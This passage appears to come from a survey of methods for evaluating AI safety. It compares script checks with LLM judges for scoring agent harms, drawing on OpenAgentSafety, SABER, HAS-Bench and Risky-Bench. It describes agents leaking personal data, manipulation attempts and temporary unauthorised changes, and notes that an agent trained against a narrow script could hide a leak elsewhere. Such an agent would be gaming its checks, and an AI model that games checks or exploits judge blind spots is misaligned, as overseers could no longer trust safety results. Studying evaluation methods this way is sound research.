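CLIP scores for art styles need particular caution. Liu and Zhang retrained an ESD model on Caravaggio's style and reported a CLIP similarity of 0.971, compared with 0.226 for the original model. Similarities between an image and a text normally stay below about 0.4, so the higher figure probably measures something else, such as similarity between two images. The style may well have returned, but this score is poor evidence that it did.

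An unrelated classifier can also be uninformative. ResNet-50 recognised a cassette player in only 6.75 per cent of the original model's pictures of one, so a rate of zero after erasure gives almost no evidence about whether the model can still draw them.

The choice of grader hardly mattered in one study, where Saha and colleagues used CLIP, Qwen2.5-VL, BLIP and Florence-2 to check the same images for erased everyday objects. For each of six erasure methods, the four results differed by less than three percentage points. RECE, for example, still produced the erased objects in 23.1 to 23.6 per cent of images, depending on the grader. All four graders learned from pictures paired with text, so they could make some of the same errors, but CLIP's results were no more favourable to the erasure methods than the others'.

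People can confirm a claim of recovery by looking at a few pictures and agreeing that they show guns. A claim that nothing was recovered is harder to check, because even if people find no guns among the pictures that the classifier rejected, another input might still produce one.

### Reading the record of what an agent did

Language-model agents act on files, websites and accounts, so some of their harms leave a record that a program can check without judging the agent's wording. As with arithmetic problems that have known answers, no trusted judge is needed, but only where someone can specify the harmful outcome in advance.

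Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAgentSafety*, built 356 tasks of this kind. One risk they cover is that an agent exposes employees' personal details by copying files to a public folder. A check for that outcome works as follows:

1. The task starts in a container, a sealed-off computing environment that holds the files and any websites the agent needs.
2. The agent receives a request. In some tasks, simulated colleagues or customers also send it messages, and some of them try to manipulate it.
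3. The agent works with a real command line, file system and browser until it finishes.
4. A Python script written for the task reads the final state of the files, databases and websites.
5. If the personal details are in the public folder, the script returns 1, for unsafe. Otherwise it returns 0.

The script's score does not depend on whether the agent sounded careful. An agent that apologised and warned about privacy, then copied the file, would still get a 1.

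Vijayvargiya and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge each agent's reasoning and actions. They calculated both unsafe rates only over tasks in which the agent got far enough to encounter the risk. The last column shows how often the judge called a run safe although the script had found harm.

| Agent's model | Unsafe according to the judge | Unsafe according to the script | Judge safe, script unsafe |
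|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.2% | 32.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% | 5.7% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.2% | 32.4% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8% | 32.8% | 6.7% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the judge and the script gave the same total but differed on many tasks, which a comparison of totals alone would have hidden. If all the columns count the same tasks, the judge missed about 30 per cent of the harm that the script recorded and must have flagged a similar number of runs that the script passed. The judge missed harm most often in tasks about security and passwords, where a small change to a file could be the only harm.

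The figures also allow a rough test of same-family preference. GPT-4.1 missed an average of 21 per cent of the recorded harm for the three OpenAI models and 25 per cent for the other four, which gives no sign of such a preference. However, the models did not all fail the same tasks, which could hide a small effect.

### Harms that leave no record

For o3-mini, the judge's unsafe rate was more than twice the script's. Much of that gap could come from different definitions, because the judge also counted failed attempts and unsafe reasoning. If an agent tries to delete a protected file but mistypes the filename, the file stays intact, and a check of the final state gives that agent the same score of 0 as an agent that refused.

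Other harms leave a record that a simple script cannot interpret. A script can confirm that an agent sent a message, but it cannot easily determine whether the message was abusive. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives two further examples. An agent may take several steps that look harmless separately but do damage together, or it may tell the user to run a dangerous command instead of running it itself.

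*SABER* therefore combines the two methods. Fixed rules first check the recorded changes and tool calls, then a language-model judge looks for harms that the rules miss. A run counts as unsafe if either finds a violation, so the judge cannot clear a run that the rules have flagged. This limits the effect of a lenient judge, but detecting harms that the rules miss still depends on the judge.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) divides the work in a similar way, and its judge is not told which experimental condition a run belongs to. This prevents the judge from favouring runs from a particular condition, though it could still miss the same problems as the agent. The study's unsafe rate includes only violations that the agent carried out, not attempts that a safeguard blocked.

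A check of only the final state can miss a temporary violation, such as when an agent changes a customer's account without permission and then restores it. *HAS-Bench* (2026) counts such a run as unsafe in its audit of individual actions, because a later correction doesn't undo the unauthorised step. A judge performs that audit, while a separate safety rate is based on checking a registry for whether the agent had authorisation. A program could also catch the temporary change if it read a log of every change.

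A test can keep a detailed log and still depend on a judge. In *Risky-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1 reads the full record of tool calls and results, then decides whether the run was safe. It has the same facts a program would have, but its verdict is still a model's interpretation of them. For some attacks, its instructions identify the forged messages or include the malicious directive, which should help it recognise harm it might otherwise miss.

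People write the scripts, so scripts can miss failures too. Vijayvargiya and colleagues often had to revise theirs after seeing what agents did, because agents reached unsafe outcomes in unexpected ways. A script that checks one public folder will miss the same file in another. An agent trained against that script could learn to put the file in a different public folder instead of keeping it private, and only a search of the rest of the system would find the leak.
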